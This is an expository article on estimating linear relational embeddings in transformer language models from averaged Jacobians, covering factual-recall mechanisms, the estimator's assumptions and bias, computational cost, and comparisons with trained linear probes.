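# Estimating linear relational embeddings from transformer Jacobians

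## Relations, hidden states and first-order approximation

A linear relational embedding represents a relation, such as the one between a musician and an instrument, as a matrix that turns a vector for the musician into a vector for the instrument. Paccanaro and Hinton (2000) introduced the idea in *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts using Linear Relational Embedding*, for small systems that learn from lists of facts. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023) applied a variant to large language models in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*. They found that for some relations, one matrix and one added vector, both computed from the model's derivatives, reproduce much of what the model does between processing a subject and producing the answer.

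For example, a model receives "Miles Davis plays the" and continues with "trumpet". The fact has three parts: a subject (Miles Davis), a relation (plays the instrument) and an object (trumpet).

### Inside the model

A language model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In the example, each word counts as one token, though a rarer name such as "Pietro Mennea" breaks into Piet, ro, Men and nea. The model looks up a vector for each token, called its embedding, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. GPT-J, the open 2021 model that Hernandez and colleagues used for most of their work, has 28 layers and six billion parameters. The vector at a token's position after a given layer is called a hidden state. One run of the model therefore produces a grid of hidden states, with a column for each token and a row for each layer.

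Each layer adds two vectors to the state it receives:

new state = old state + attention output + MLP output

Attention moves information between positions. Each layer has several attention heads. At each position, a head computes weights over that position and the earlier ones, multiplies the states there by a fixed matrix, and sums the results in proportion to the weights. The state at "Davis" therefore can't depend on "plays the", which comes later, though it can depend on example sentences placed earlier in the prompt. The state at "the" can depend on the whole prompt. The multilayer perceptron (MLP) consists of two matrices with a nonlinear function between them and processes each position separately.

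Layer normalization precedes these components. It shifts and rescales a state so that its coordinates have a standard mean and spread. Doubling a state doesn't change the normalized result, so a component's output depends on the state's direction and hardly at all on its length.

The decoder head, D, follows the last layer. It normalizes the hidden state at the final position, here the position of "the", and multiplies it by a matrix to produce a score for every token in the vocabulary (about 50,000 in GPT-J). The token with the highest score is the model's prediction. This token may be only the first part of a longer answer, such as "Wash" for "Washington".

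The subject state, s, is the hidden state at the last token of the subject, "Davis", at some chosen layer. The object state, o, is the final-layer hidden state at "the", from which the decoder head produces "trumpet". It comes from the position before the answer because the answer is not yet in the text.

The logit lens is a way to inspect any cell of the grid. It applies the decoder head directly to a hidden state from an intermediate layer, as if the model ended there, and lists the highest-scoring tokens. In GPT-2, these lists are often unreadable in the first layers and approach the final prediction well before the last layer.

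### How facts gather at the subject

The 2023 method adopted an account of factual recall from two earlier studies. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) looked for the hidden states on which a factual answer depends. Their technique, causal tracing, runs the model three times. In the first run, they process the prompt normally and save every state. In the second, they add noise to the subject's embeddings, which makes the right answer less probable. In the third, they keep the noise but restore a single saved state and measure how much of the lost probability returns.

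They did this for 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring one state, at the subject's last token in layer 15, brought back 8.7 of those points. Restoring MLP outputs at that token brought back up to 6.6 points, and restoring attention outputs only 1.6. Attention mattered more at the last token of the prompt, in late layers. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) reports a similar structure in GPT-J, except that attention also has a strong effect in the very first layers at the subject's last token, probably because the model is assembling a name from several tokens.

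Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, traced how the information travels from there. They stopped the final position from attending to chosen earlier positions over a window of several layers, and measured how the probability of the answer changed. Blocking the subject in the middle and upper layers cut the probability by up to 60%. Blocking the other words in earlier layers cut it by 35 to 45%. So the relation reaches the final position first, and the information about the subject arrives later.

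By then, the subject's last token holds much more than a name. Geva and colleagues applied the decoder head to its hidden state, as in the logit lens. For Joe Montana, at layer 22 of GPT-J, the top tokens include "football", "NFL", "quarterback" and "retired". They then took the top 50 tokens and measured the share that occur in Wikipedia passages about the subject, leaving out common words. This share rises through the layers to nearly 50%, compared with 4.1% in GPT-2 and 11.5% in GPT-J for the average of the subject's raw token embeddings. They call this process enrichment. When they switched off ten consecutive MLP sublayers early in GPT-2, the share fell by about 88%; switching off attention instead reduced it by less than 30%. They acknowledge that the decoder head gives only a rough reading of early layers, so the exact shape of the rise is less reliable than the effect of removing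 the MLPs.

The last step is extraction. In 68.2% of the GPT-2 queries, the eventual answer was the top token in at least one attention update to the final position. In the subject's hidden state, the same answer ranked about 1,000th on average. Attention must therefore be selecting the requested attribute from among many, since copying the most prominent one would give the wrong token.

On this account of the running example, MLPs in the early and middle layers add facts to the state at "Davis", such as the trumpet and perhaps his birthplace in Alton, Illinois, while "plays the" shapes the state at the final position. In the upper layers, attention heads at the final position extract the instrument from the "Davis" state, and the decoder head turns the result into "trumpet". Hernandez and colleagues cite both studies as their reason for reading s at the last token of the subject. They then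 asked what computation leads from s to o. If s already contains the trumpet, the remaining computation could be fairly simple. An attention head with fixed attention weights only applies a matrix, but in the real model those weights depend on the states, and there are more MLPs between s and o.

Research on newer models broadly supports this account but complicates some details. *Too Late to Recall* (2025) finds the same two sites, early layers at the subject and middle-to-late layers at the last token, in every language model it tests. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho and colleagues, 2025) covers 17 models and finds that in Qwen models, and in DeepSeek models based on Qwen, early attention layers contribute heavily alongside the MLPs. The size of that contribution is uncertain because the paper's tests give conflicting results. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B,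 severing the attention layers with the most concentrated effect reduced that effect by 8%, compared with 84% for the MLP layers, but blocking early attention removed many of the subject's attributes. Which component adds the attributes may not matter much for a method that reads the subject's last token from a middle layer.

Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, tested when enrichment is complete. They froze the subject's states at one layer, copied them into all later layers, and checked whether the model still gave the right answer. For most facts, LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B still answered correctly when the states were frozen from the early-middle layers onward. Completing the enrichment took several layers, often not adjacent ones, and for most facts a second set of layers could also complete it.

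*Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (Niwa, Kaneko and Inui, 2026) poses more of a problem for a map that starts from s alone. It uses prompts such as "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for", where the answer changes with the year. In all four models studied, the year alters the subject state, but information about it also reaches the final position directly, so some of what determines an answer can bypass the subject.

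### Slopes, tangents and Jacobians

The estimator rests on the idea of a tangent line. Take the function f(x) = x². At x = 3 its value is 9 and its slope is 6, so close to that point

f(x) ≈ 9 + 6(x − 3) = 6x − 9.

A first-order Taylor approximation of a function is its value at a chosen point plus the slope there times the distance from that point. For f(x) = x² at x = 3, this gives the line 6x − 9. At x = 3.1 the line gives 9.6, and the true value is 9.61. At x = 5 it gives 21, and the true value is 25. Approximating at x = 1 instead gives the line 2x − 1, which is only 9 at x = 5. A single line approximates a function well over a range of inputs only where the function is nearly straight.

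The function 6x is linear in the strict sense. It maps zero to zero, and doubling the input doubles the output. The function 6x − 9 is affine, meaning it is a linear function plus a constant. For a vector s, a linear map has the form Ws, where W is a matrix, and an affine map has the form Ws + b, where b is a fixed vector called the bias. Researchers often call both kinds of map "linear", and the "linear" relational embeddings of transformers are usually affine.

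When a function has several inputs and several outputs, its slope becomes a table, the Jacobian, with a row for each output and a column for each input. Let f(x, y) = (xy, x + y). At the point x = 2, y = 3 the Jacobian is

| | per unit of x | per unit of y |
|---|---|---|
| change in xy | 3 | 2 |
| change in x + y | 1 | 1 |

If both inputs rise by 0.1, the table predicts that the outputs rise by 0.5 and 0.2. The true changes are 0.51 and 0.2.

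The step from subject state to object state is a function of this kind, only much larger. Hold the rest of the prompt fixed, and everything the model computes between the two becomes a function F, with o = F(s). Hidden states in GPT-J have 4,096 coordinates, so the Jacobian of F has nearly 17 million entries, each giving the rate at which one coordinate of o changes with one coordinate of s. The software that calculates gradients during training can calculate these too. Around a particular subject state s₀, the approximation is

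F(s) ≈ F(s₀) + W(s − s₀) = Ws + b, where b = F(s₀) − Ws₀

and W is the Jacobian at s₀. This is the tangent line again, with W in the place of 6 and b in the place of −9.

If s₀ is the hidden state for Miles Davis, the formula is exact for Miles Davis because the second term vanishes. This doesn't show whether the same W and b also give "tuba" for the tuba player Carol Jantsch and "guitar" for Cat Stevens, since a derivative describes F only near one point. It is an empirical hypothesis that F is close enough to affine across all the subjects of a relation, and Hernandez and colleagues found that it holds for some relations and fails for others.

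### Relations as learned matrices

Paccanaro and Hinton developed the original linear relational embedding without a language model, using triples of symbols such as (Colin, aunt, Jennifer). They represented each concept as a vector and each relation as a matrix. Multiplying the first concept's vector by the relation's matrix should give a vector close to the second concept's.

They illustrate this with arithmetic modulo 10. The digits 0 to 9 are placed around a circle, 36 degrees apart, and "+3" is the matrix that rotates a vector by 108 degrees. The digit 4 is at 144 degrees, so rotating it by 108 gives 252 degrees, the position of 7. They wrote this solution by hand. Given 70 of the 90 possible triples, their learning procedure found an equivalent solution, with the digits in a different order around the circle, and completed all 90 correctly.

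Learning adjusts all the vectors and matrices together. Simply minimizing the distance between the product Ra and the correct answer b fails, because the procedure can bring every distance to zero by shrinking everything to zero. Paccanaro and Hinton therefore maximized, over all triples, the sum of

log [ exp(−‖Ra − b‖²) / Σᵢ exp(−‖Ra − vᵢ‖²) ]

where a is the vector of the first concept, R is the matrix of the relation and the vᵢ are the vectors of all known concepts. The fraction is the probability of the right answer in competition with every other concept, so learning pulls Ra towards b and pushes it away from the rest.

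Their harder test used two family trees of the same shape, one English and one Italian, with 24 people, 12 relations and 112 triples. The system learned all 112 triples using vectors of only three dimensions. It also answered correctly when they held out 12 triples, even when these included both facts about Colin's aunts. Earlier neural networks typically made an error or two with just four triples held out. In a simpler two-dimensional version, one coordinate came to separate the English from the Italians and the other to track generations, although the data did not label either feature.

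Paccanaro and Hinton, in *Learning Distributed Representations by Mapping Concepts and Relations into a Linear Space*, trace most of the method's errors on family trees to the system treating "brother of" as "son of the parents of", which makes a man his own brother. Each relation also needs its own matrix, whose size grows with the square of the dimension, and adding a new relation to a trained system in a high-dimensional space took a very large number of triples. The journal version, Paccanaro and Hinton (2001), has the same title as the 2000 report and is the one that papers on transformers usually cite.

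Hernandez and colleagues keep the central equation in their transformer version, but they train nothing. The vectors are hidden states that the model already produces, and the matrix is derived from the model's own computation. In the original method, a matrix's input and output lie in the same space of concepts, and the answer is the nearest concept on a closed list. In a transformer, s comes from a middle layer and o from the last one, and the decoder head selects the answer from the whole vocabulary. Xia and Kalita (2025), in *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models*, note two further differences, the bias b and a scaling factor on W.

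Success also means something different without training. Paccanaro and Hinton's procedure adjusted the concept vectors until matrices could relate them, so a linear solution was the goal. GPT-J was trained only to predict the next token, which does not require the step from "Davis" to "trumpet" to be affine.

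## The case for taking the map from the model's own derivatives

One way to test whether the step from "Davis" to "trumpet" is roughly affine would be to collect pairs of subject and object states and fit a matrix and a bias to them. The result would be a probe, a small model trained on another model's hidden states. Hernandez et al. (ICLR 2024) chose not to train a probe because it can learn to solve a task by itself, and its success then shows little about the model that supplied the states.

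GPT-J's hidden states have 4,096 dimensions, so a matrix acting on them can send any eight linearly independent states exactly to any eight targets, even random ones. A perfect fit to eight musicians and their instruments would therefore be no evidence about how the model relates musicians to instruments.

Testing the probe on new musicians exposes that kind of failure but can miss a subtler one. Suppose subject states record both a musician's instrument and birthplace, and most of the New Orleans musicians in the sample play the trumpet. A fitted map may use birthplace to predict the trumpet, and it will often be right about similar musicians even if the model ignores birthplace at this step. The Jacobian doesn't have this problem, because if changing the birthplace in s leaves o unchanged, it maps that change to zero. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*,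 call an averaged Jacobian a causal operator in this sense, since it gives the effect of a small intervention on a hidden state. They study the Jacobian lens, a related tool that reads hidden states through a Jacobian averaged over many prompts, with no relation specified.

Estimating the map from derivatives also takes few examples. For GPT-J, W and b together contain about 16.8 million numbers. Eight pairs of states provide only 8 × 4,096 = 32,768 numbers to fit, so a regression needs some convention, such as preferring small entries, to choose among the many possible solutions. The Jacobian at a single subject gives a complete estimate of W. Hernandez and colleagues averaged eight Jacobians, and a linear regression on eight examples agreed with the model less often than their estimate did.

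The method needs no training, but it has a few settings, such as the layer at which to read s, that are fitted to the data. Hernandez and colleagues tried many values and kept those that scored best. Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, reran the estimator on seven models and chose among 36 combinations of settings for each relation. They chose the settings on the same subjects that they scored, and they acknowledge that this leaves them without a separate test set. Picking the best of 36 maps can raise a score somewhat, but it gives far less freedom to fit the data than adjusting 16.8 million numbers.

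In *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models*, Valer, Gresele and colleagues (2026) consider the Jacobian approximation crude and computationally demanding, and train a probe instead.

### From one tangent to an average

We can write the model's computation as o = F(s, c), where c is the context, all the text around the subject. To evaluate F for a new s, we would overwrite the hidden state at the subject's last token at the chosen layer, leave the other states at that layer unchanged, including those at "Miles" and "plays the", and run the remaining layers.

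As before, the tangent at one reference subject s₀ is the affine map Ws + b with W = J₀ and b = F(s₀, c) − J₀s₀, where J₀ is the Jacobian at s₀. If F were exactly affine, every reference subject would give the same W and the same b, and one would be enough. Since F is not exactly affine, Hernandez and colleagues take n reference subjects s₁, …, sₙ, each in its own context cᵢ, and average both quantities:

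W = mean of Jᵢ

b = mean of [F(sᵢ, cᵢ) − Jᵢsᵢ]

Rohweder and colleagues rearrange the sum in a way that makes it easier to picture. For a new subject s, the prediction is

Ws + b = mean of [F(sᵢ, cᵢ) + Jᵢ(s − sᵢ)].

We can predict the object state for Cat Stevens by starting from the object state for Miles Davis and adding the Davis Jacobian times the difference between the two subject states. We then do the same from each of the other reference musicians and average the eight predictions. In practice, Hernandez and colleagues also multiply W by a constant above 1 because the averaged slope is too small.

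### What the average assumes

Averaging is justified if F is an affine function plus an error that cancels out:

F(s, c) = Ws + b + ε(s)

Hernandez and colleagues assume that the error ε(s) and its derivative ε′(s) both average to zero over the subjects of the relation. The Jacobian at sᵢ is W + ε′(sᵢ), so individual Jacobians may be wrong, but their mean over many subjects is an unbiased estimate of W because the errors cancel on average.

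The assumption is quite strong. F can be nonlinear, but its deviations from linearity must cancel out across the subjects, and nothing in a language model's training guarantees that. The assumption also concerns the average over all subjects, while the method uses eight.

For the bias, the two conditions are not enough. Substituting the same expression for F into the formula for b gives

F(sᵢ, cᵢ) − Jᵢsᵢ = b + ε(sᵢ) − ε′(sᵢ)sᵢ.

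The mean of ε(sᵢ) is zero by assumption, but the mean of the product ε′(sᵢ)sᵢ need not be. It is zero only if the slope errors are also uncorrelated with the subject state sᵢ. This term doesn't appear in the derivation in the 2023 paper's appendix because the appendix subtracts the averaged W times s, whereas the main text defines b by subtracting each subject's own Jacobian times s.

A function of one variable shows the difference. Take F(s) = s² with reference points 1 and 3.

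| Reference point | Value of F | Slope | Tangent line |
|---|---|---|---|
| s = 1 | 1 | 2 | 2s − 1 |
| s = 3 | 9 | 6 | 6s − 9 |
| Average | 5 | 4 | 4s − 5 |

The estimator returns W = 4 and b = −5. Now fit a line to the two points by least squares. Yan and colleagues give the general solution, which in one dimension is

slope = Cov(F, s) / Var(s), intercept = mean of F − slope × mean of s.

The values of F lie 4 below and 4 above their mean, and the points lie 1 below and 1 above theirs. The covariance is therefore 4 and the variance of the points is 1, so the slope is 4/1 = 4, as before. The intercept is 5 − 4 × 2 = −3. The fitted line, 4s − 3, passes through both points, while the averaged tangent, 4s − 5, is 2 too low at each of them.

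The gap of 2 is the covariance between slope and position. The slopes, 2 and 6, lie 2 below and 2 above their mean, and the positions lie 1 below and 1 above theirs, so the covariance is (2 × 1 + 2 × 1)/2 = 2. This holds in general, because the mean of a product is the product of the means plus the covariance:

mean of (slope × s) = W × mean of s + Cov(slope, s)

The averaged intercept is the mean of F minus the left-hand side, while the least-squares intercept is the mean of F minus only the first term on the right. Because the two slopes agree here, the averaged intercept is lower by exactly the covariance.

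The error relative to the fitted line is zero at both reference points, and its derivative is −2 at one and +2 at the other. Both stated conditions hold exactly, but the averaged bias is still off by 2. The average slope equals the least-squares slope here only because F is quadratic and there are two points. For F(s) = s³ at the same points, the average slope is 15 and the least-squares slope is 13.

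Averaging intercepts is not always worse. At s = 2, where s² = 4, the averaged tangent gives 3 and the fitted line gives 5, so each is off by 1. The averaged tangent is too low because the tangents of s² all lie below the curve.

In a transformer, the gap is a vector, the mean of (Jᵢ − W)(sᵢ − s̄), where s̄ is the mean subject state. This vector is the same for every subject, so it can't help distinguish one musician from another, but it can shift all the predictions towards some tokens and away from others. It is unlikely to be exactly zero, because the Jacobian varies with the subject state. Layer normalization alone causes some variation, since it makes a component less sensitive to a given change when the state has a larger norm. Anyone who prefers the least-squares bias can compute it from the same runs of the model, as the mean of F minus W s̄.

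Averaging Jacobians can also produce a W that behaves unlike any of them. If one Jacobian rotates its input 90 degrees to the left and another rotates it 90 degrees to the right, both preserve length, but their average is the zero matrix. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) warn of this problem in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*. They computed Jacobians from a middle layer to the last layer in four open models, on prompts that ranged from Wikipedia articles to Python code. They found that the average's singular values, which measure how strongly a matrix stretches its main directions, could differ greatly from those of the individual Jacobians.

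A relation's reference prompts resemble each other much more than Wikipedia resembles Python, so their Jacobians should be more alike. Some cancellation may even be useful. Ostrow and colleagues split each Jacobian into a shared part and a context-specific part, and show that averaging suppresses the specific part when its effects in different contexts overlap little. If the specific parts are independent and average to zero, averaging over n subjects divides their typical size by the square root of n, leaving about 45% with five subjects and 35% with eight. The remainder is the response that the subjects have in common, which is what a map for the relation is supposed to describe. However, the average also loses whatever the model does differently for different musicians.

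### The procedure

The full procedure for one relation, as Hernandez and colleagues carried it out, is as follows.

1. Collect subject–object pairs and a prompt template such as "[subject] plays the". Keep the facts that the model completes correctly.
2. Draw eight reference subjects at random. For each one, build a prompt that puts the other seven facts in front as complete sentences and ends just before the object. In a shorter version with three athletes, two sentences about LeBron James and basketball and about Roger Federer and tennis precede "Lionel Messi plays the sport of".
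3. Run the model on each prompt. Save s at the last token of the subject, after the chosen layer, and o at the last token of the prompt, after the final layer.
4. Backpropagate from o to s to obtain the Jacobian Jᵢ, and compute the intercept oᵢ − Jᵢsᵢ.
5. Average the eight Jacobians to get W and the eight intercepts to get b.
6. Read s for each remaining subject, compute the map's output with W scaled up, apply the decoder head, and compare the top token with the model's own.

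The example sentences in step 2 make the model more likely to name an instrument than some other plausible word after "plays the". However, attention lets the state at "Messi" depend on earlier example sentences about sport, so the subject state may already contain some information about the relation. Hernandez and colleagues checked this by applying their maps to subject states from prompts that contained only the subject's name and got similar results.

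Example sentences may also help because, like any earlier text, they move the subject away from the start of the prompt. Rohweder and colleagues noticed that subject states in some models, including Qwen3 8B, were abnormally large when the subject came first. In a separate experiment without examples, they put a line break before the subject to avoid this.

The correctness filter in step 1 seems to matter less for the reference subjects than one might expect. Merullo, Smith and colleagues, in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025), built maps for 25 of the factual relations from eight examples each, without requiring the model to answer them correctly. Examples the model got wrong worked as well as correct ones. This makes sense if the model processes an unfamiliar musician much as it does a famous one but arrives at the wrong instrument, because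 the Jacobian describes that processing whether or not the answer is true. Dropping the filter also let them use the same examples for every model and training checkpoint they compared.

*Linear-Relational*, an MIT-licensed Python package, builds such maps for models from the Hugging Face library. Its introductory example gives GPT-2 four prompts about cities and countries, reads the subject at layer 8 and the object at layer 10, and returns a map that users can apply to new states or invert. The function is named "train", although the method involves no training. The package's last code change was in August 2024, according to Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, so it may need adjusting for recent models.

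### What a Jacobian costs

Backpropagation starts from a single number and works backwards through the layers, computing how that number changes with every coordinate of an earlier state. A backward pass from one coordinate of o therefore gives one row of the Jacobian. GPT-J's object state has 4,096 coordinates, so a full Jacobian takes 4,096 passes, and Jacobians for eight reference subjects take 32,768. Software can run many of these passes in parallel, but this doesn't reduce the total computation. Storage is less of a problem, since each Jacobian takes up about 67 megabytes at 32-bit precision.

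The original experiments repeated the estimate up to 24 times for each of 47 relations. That comes to about 9,000 Jacobians, with 37 million rows in total, for one layer per relation.

When the aim is only to predict objects for a known list of subjects, computation can be saved by not building the Jacobians. The prediction formula uses each Jacobian only in a product with a vector, Jᵢ(s − sᵢ), and Rohweder and colleagues compute these products directly. To multiply J by a vector u, they first backpropagate from the dot product of o with a placeholder vector v, which gives Jᵀv. The dot product of Jᵀv with u equals the dot product of v with Ju, so differentiating it with respect to v gives Ju.

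Each Jacobian-vector product takes a small, constant number of passes through the model, regardless of the hidden state's size. A relation with 30 test subjects and eight reference subjects needs 240 products instead of 32,768 backward passes. The largest relation in the dataset has nearly 1,000 subjects and needs about 8,000 products, so the saving is smaller.

This shortcut has drawbacks. The fastest implementations of attention don't support second derivatives, so Rohweder and colleagues had to use a slower one. Editing a subject state by inverting the map also requires the matrix itself, or at least its main directions, which the products for a list of subjects don't provide. Still, the amount of computation that Valer and colleagues object to has become modest. Rohweder and colleagues' whole study, which covers seven models of up to 27 billion parameters and includes several analyses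 besides the maps, takes roughly 35 hours on one A100 GPU, plus a large amount of CPU time for counting words in training data.

According to *U-Space* (2026), the suggested number of prompts in the Jacobian lens's reference implementation is about 100, with backward passes again taking most of the time. Those prompts need no labels, and the resulting lens works for any subject matter. A linear relational embedding needs only eight prompts, but they must state facts of one relation, and each new relation needs another eight.

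### The relations and the models

Hernandez and colleagues assembled 47 relations in four groups. They wrote three of the groups themselves. For the fourth, the factual relations, they took six from Wikidata and the rest from CounterFact, a dataset that Meng and colleagues built for their work on editing facts.

| Group | Sample relations | Relations | Facts | Facts GPT-J completed correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
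| Factual | capital of a country, instrument of a musician | 26 | 9,696 | 4,652 |
| Commonsense | color of a fruit, tool for a task | 8 | 374 | 219 |
| Linguistic | past tense of a verb, first letter of a word | 6 | 806 | 507 |
| Bias | gender of an occupation, religion of a name | 7 | 213 | 96 |
| Total | | 47 | 11,089 | 5,474 |

The bias group records stereotyped associations, such as a gender for "doctor", so the "correct" answer there is the stereotype.

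GPT-J passed the filter on about half of the facts, so the published results describe only how it retrieves the facts it gets right. The facts covered also differ between models. Of 994 people in the relation "mother of", GPT-J named the right mother for about 183, GPT-2 XL for 84, and Meta's LLaMA-13B for 614.

The relations differ greatly in size. "Mother of" is the largest, and four relations have only 19 facts. For each relation, Hernandez and colleagues drew up to 24 different sets of reference subjects and averaged the scores. Averaging reduces the effect of which subjects were drawn, but it doesn't add facts. For example, the capital-city relation has 24 countries. With eight set aside as references, each trial tests 16, so one country changes a trial's score by about six percentage points.

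Later work has reused this dataset heavily, including on models much newer than GPT-J. Rohweder and colleagues kept the 28 relations whose subjects are named entities and ran them on OLMo-3-7B, Gemma 2 9B, two Qwen models and three others, including GPT-J.

### How much the examples and the wording matter

In GPT-J, scores for most relations begin to level off after about five reference subjects. Hernandez and colleagues used eight because that was the most they could fit on one graphics card with 48 gigabytes of memory.

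However, their test changes two things together. With n references, each prompt contains n − 1 example sentences, so increasing n both adds Jacobians to the average and makes the prompt clearer. Either could explain the leveling off. Later studies separated the two numbers. Merullo and colleagues used eight Jacobians and five examples per prompt, while Rohweder and colleagues used eight example facts and a separate set of eight reference subjects.

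A map estimated from a single reference subject can be usable, but its accuracy depends heavily on which subject is chosen. *Identifying Linear Relational Concepts in Large Language Models* (Chanin, Hunter and Camburu, 2023) inverts such maps in Llama2-7b to find a direction for each object, such as "located in France", and uses these directions to classify subjects. Accuracy was 69% when the one reference subject had a different object from the direction's, such as a Japanese city for the France direction, and 31% when it had the same object.

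The formula for b suggests a reason. With one reference s₀, the inverse starts from o − b = o − F(s₀) + Ws₀. If s₀ is a French city, o and F(s₀) nearly cancel, leaving mostly Ws₀. The direction then reflects everything W preserves about that city, with no contrast to separate the part that means France. Averaging over several subjects with different objects avoids this dependence on one city.

With eight references, the choice of references seems to matter much less, at least for the bias. Rohweder and colleagues redrew the eight subjects used for the bias 500 times in OLMo-3-7B while keeping the Jacobian term fixed. Across all the draws, the map gave the right sport for 21 to 23 of 24 athletes, and the right capital for 10 to 14 of 22 countries whose capital is not their largest city. They didn't redraw the subjects used for W, so the test covers only the bias.

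The wording of the prompt could also matter, since each Jacobian depends on the context c. Hernandez and colleagues tried several templates for four relations in GPT-J and measured faithfulness, the share of new subjects for which the map's top token matches the model's.

| Relation | Templates tried | Range of mean faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Capital of a country | 4 | 0.84 to 0.87 |
| Sport of an athlete | 3 | 0.78 to 0.81 |
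| Occupation of a person | 3 | 0.41 to 0.46 |
| Superlative of an adjective | 2 | 0.92 to 0.93 |

For capitals, the two templates ending in "the city of" scored 0.87 and the two ending in "is" scored 0.84. This difference of 0.03 amounts to half a country per trial and is smaller than the variation in a single template's score across sets of reference subjects, which had a standard deviation of 0.07 to 0.09. Success at editing the model's answer changed just as little.

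Four relations in one model are limited evidence, and Valer and colleagues found that rewording had more varied effects in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. Their comparison was harsher, though, because they used a trained probe on relations such as whether a sentence is true, and a new wording could also change the permitted answers from "Yes" and "No" to "True" and "False". The templates for capitals all have the same answer for a given country.

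## The case for fitting the map to data, and when the two methods agree

Valer and colleagues train a probe to test whether any linear map can recover the model's answer from a hidden state. Hernandez and colleagues ask a different question with the Jacobian, which describes how the model responds when that state changes. A better linear map may exist even when the Jacobian map fails, so it makes sense for Valer and colleagues to search for the best one.

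A function's derivative can differ greatly from its overall slope even when the function is almost straight. For example, F(s) = s + 0.1 sin(50s) never strays more than 0.1 from the line F = s, but its derivative, 1 + 5 cos(50s), swings between −4 and 6. Averaging the derivative at eight random points typically misses the overall slope of 1 by about 1.25, while fitting a line to the values of F at eight points spread between 0 and 10 typically misses it by about 0.01. A deep network could behave like this, since a small change in s passes through many attention and MLP layers before it reaches o. Fitting avoids the problem because it uses the differences between whole subjects, and predictions for new subjects depend on differences of that size.

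### The 2023 comparison

Hernandez and colleagues compared five ways of getting from the subject to the object in GPT-J.

| Map | Formula | What comes from the examples |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | s | Nothing |
| Translation | s + b | b, the mean of o − s |
| Linear regression | Ws + b | W and b, fitted to eight pairs |
| Jacobian map on raw embeddings | βWe + b | W and b, from derivatives |
| Jacobian map | βWs + b | W and b, from derivatives |

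Here e is the subject's token embedding, before any layer has processed it, and β is the constant that scales up W. The identity map is the logit lens applied to s. The Jacobian map on hidden states agreed with GPT-J most often in each of the four groups of relations.

The simpler map on raw embeddings would score well if names alone were enough to predict the answers, as a Japanese surname suggests a birthplace. Its low scores mean that the full map depends on what the early layers add to the subject. Translation adds the same vector to every musician's s. This can raise the scores of all instruments together, but s must already separate trumpet from guitar in a way the decoder head can use. Geva and colleagues' results for GPT-2 showed that it usually doesn't. The matrix W is needed to convert the relevant part of s into a form that the decoder head can read.

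Regression is the only one of these alternatives that could in principle match the Jacobian map, but it has almost no chance of doing so with eight examples. Eight subject states differ from their mean in at most seven independent directions, out of 4,096. Regression usually takes the smallest matrix that fits, which ignores all the other directions. Its output is always the mean of the eight object states plus some mixture of the differences among them. If none of the eight musicians plays the tuba, the regression has to produce "tuba" by mixing the object states for other instruments, such as the trumpet and guitar. The problem is worse for the capital-city relation, because no test country shares its capital with a reference country.

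A Jacobian doesn't have this limit, because even one covers all 4,096 directions, including those that would turn a trumpeter into a tuba player.

Comparing the methods on equal numbers of examples also gives the Jacobian method far more compute. One forward pass gives a pair of states for the regression, while one full Jacobian takes 4,096 backward passes. With the compute needed for eight Jacobians, a regression could have tens of thousands of pairs, if the relation had that many subjects. The 2023 result is therefore good evidence that derivatives make better use of a few examples, but it is little evidence about whether a well-fitted map would do better.

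### Fits with more data

Valer and colleagues fitted the map to thousands of examples, with whole sentences in place of subjects and questions in place of relations. The sentence might be "Yesterday, we watched a movie" and the question might ask for its tense.

They run the model on the sentence alone and save the hidden state at its last token. In a separate run, they add an instruction and a list of allowed answers, and record the model's probabilities p(y) for those answers. The probe has a weight vector w and a bias b for each answer, and it predicts

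p̂(y) = exp(w_y · s + b_y) / Σ exp(w_y′ · s + b_y′),

where the sum runs over the allowed answers. Training minimizes the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two distributions, averaged over sentences:

mean of Σ p(y) log [p(y) / p̂(y)].

The divergence is zero when the probe's probabilities equal the model's, and large when the probe gives a low probability to an answer that the model favors. (The equation in the paper has the fraction upside down, which would make the result negative.)

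They trained on 80% of each dataset and tested on the rest. The F1 scores below combine precision and recall to measure agreement with the model's own answers at a middle layer. A score of 1 means perfect agreement.

| Dataset | Sentences | Allowed answers | Probe, Llama-3.1-8B | Probe, Gemma-2-2B | Jacobian map, Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 9,542 | 20 | 0.98 | 0.62 | 0.48 |
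| Tense | 10,000 | 3 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.48 |
| Subjectivity | 8,090 | 2 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| Truth | 9,123 | 2 | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.92 |

In Llama, too, the Jacobian map came close to the probe only on truth, where it was slightly worse. On subjectivity in Llama and language in Gemma, the map's fairly frequent agreement with the model is misleading. The map and the model both strongly favored a few answers, such as "Arabic" and "Swahili", and the map almost never matched the true labels. Gemma's subjectivity scores mean little for either method, because Gemma gave the same answer to nearly every sentence.

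The tense results are the strongest evidence here that a linear map can exist where the Jacobian estimate misses it, but the comparison was very uneven. The Jacobian map used five reference sentences, while the probe trained on more than 6,000. The two methods also used different prompts, so they predicted different sets of answers. The search for the scaling factor β stopped at 5, which was the best value in four of the eight cases, so a larger value might have helped. Even so, on truth in Gemma, the Jacobian map built from five sentences outperformed the probe trained on about 7,300.

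The probe also has an easier target. For a question with two possible answers, the probe for Llama has 8,194 parameters and only has to choose between two tokens. The Jacobian map has nearly 17 million parameters and must reproduce a whole object state, from which the decoder head can pick one token out of the full vocabulary.

The Jacobian map did take more computation in this setting. It took about 30 minutes per relation for one layer, while the probe took about 40 minutes for all layers together.

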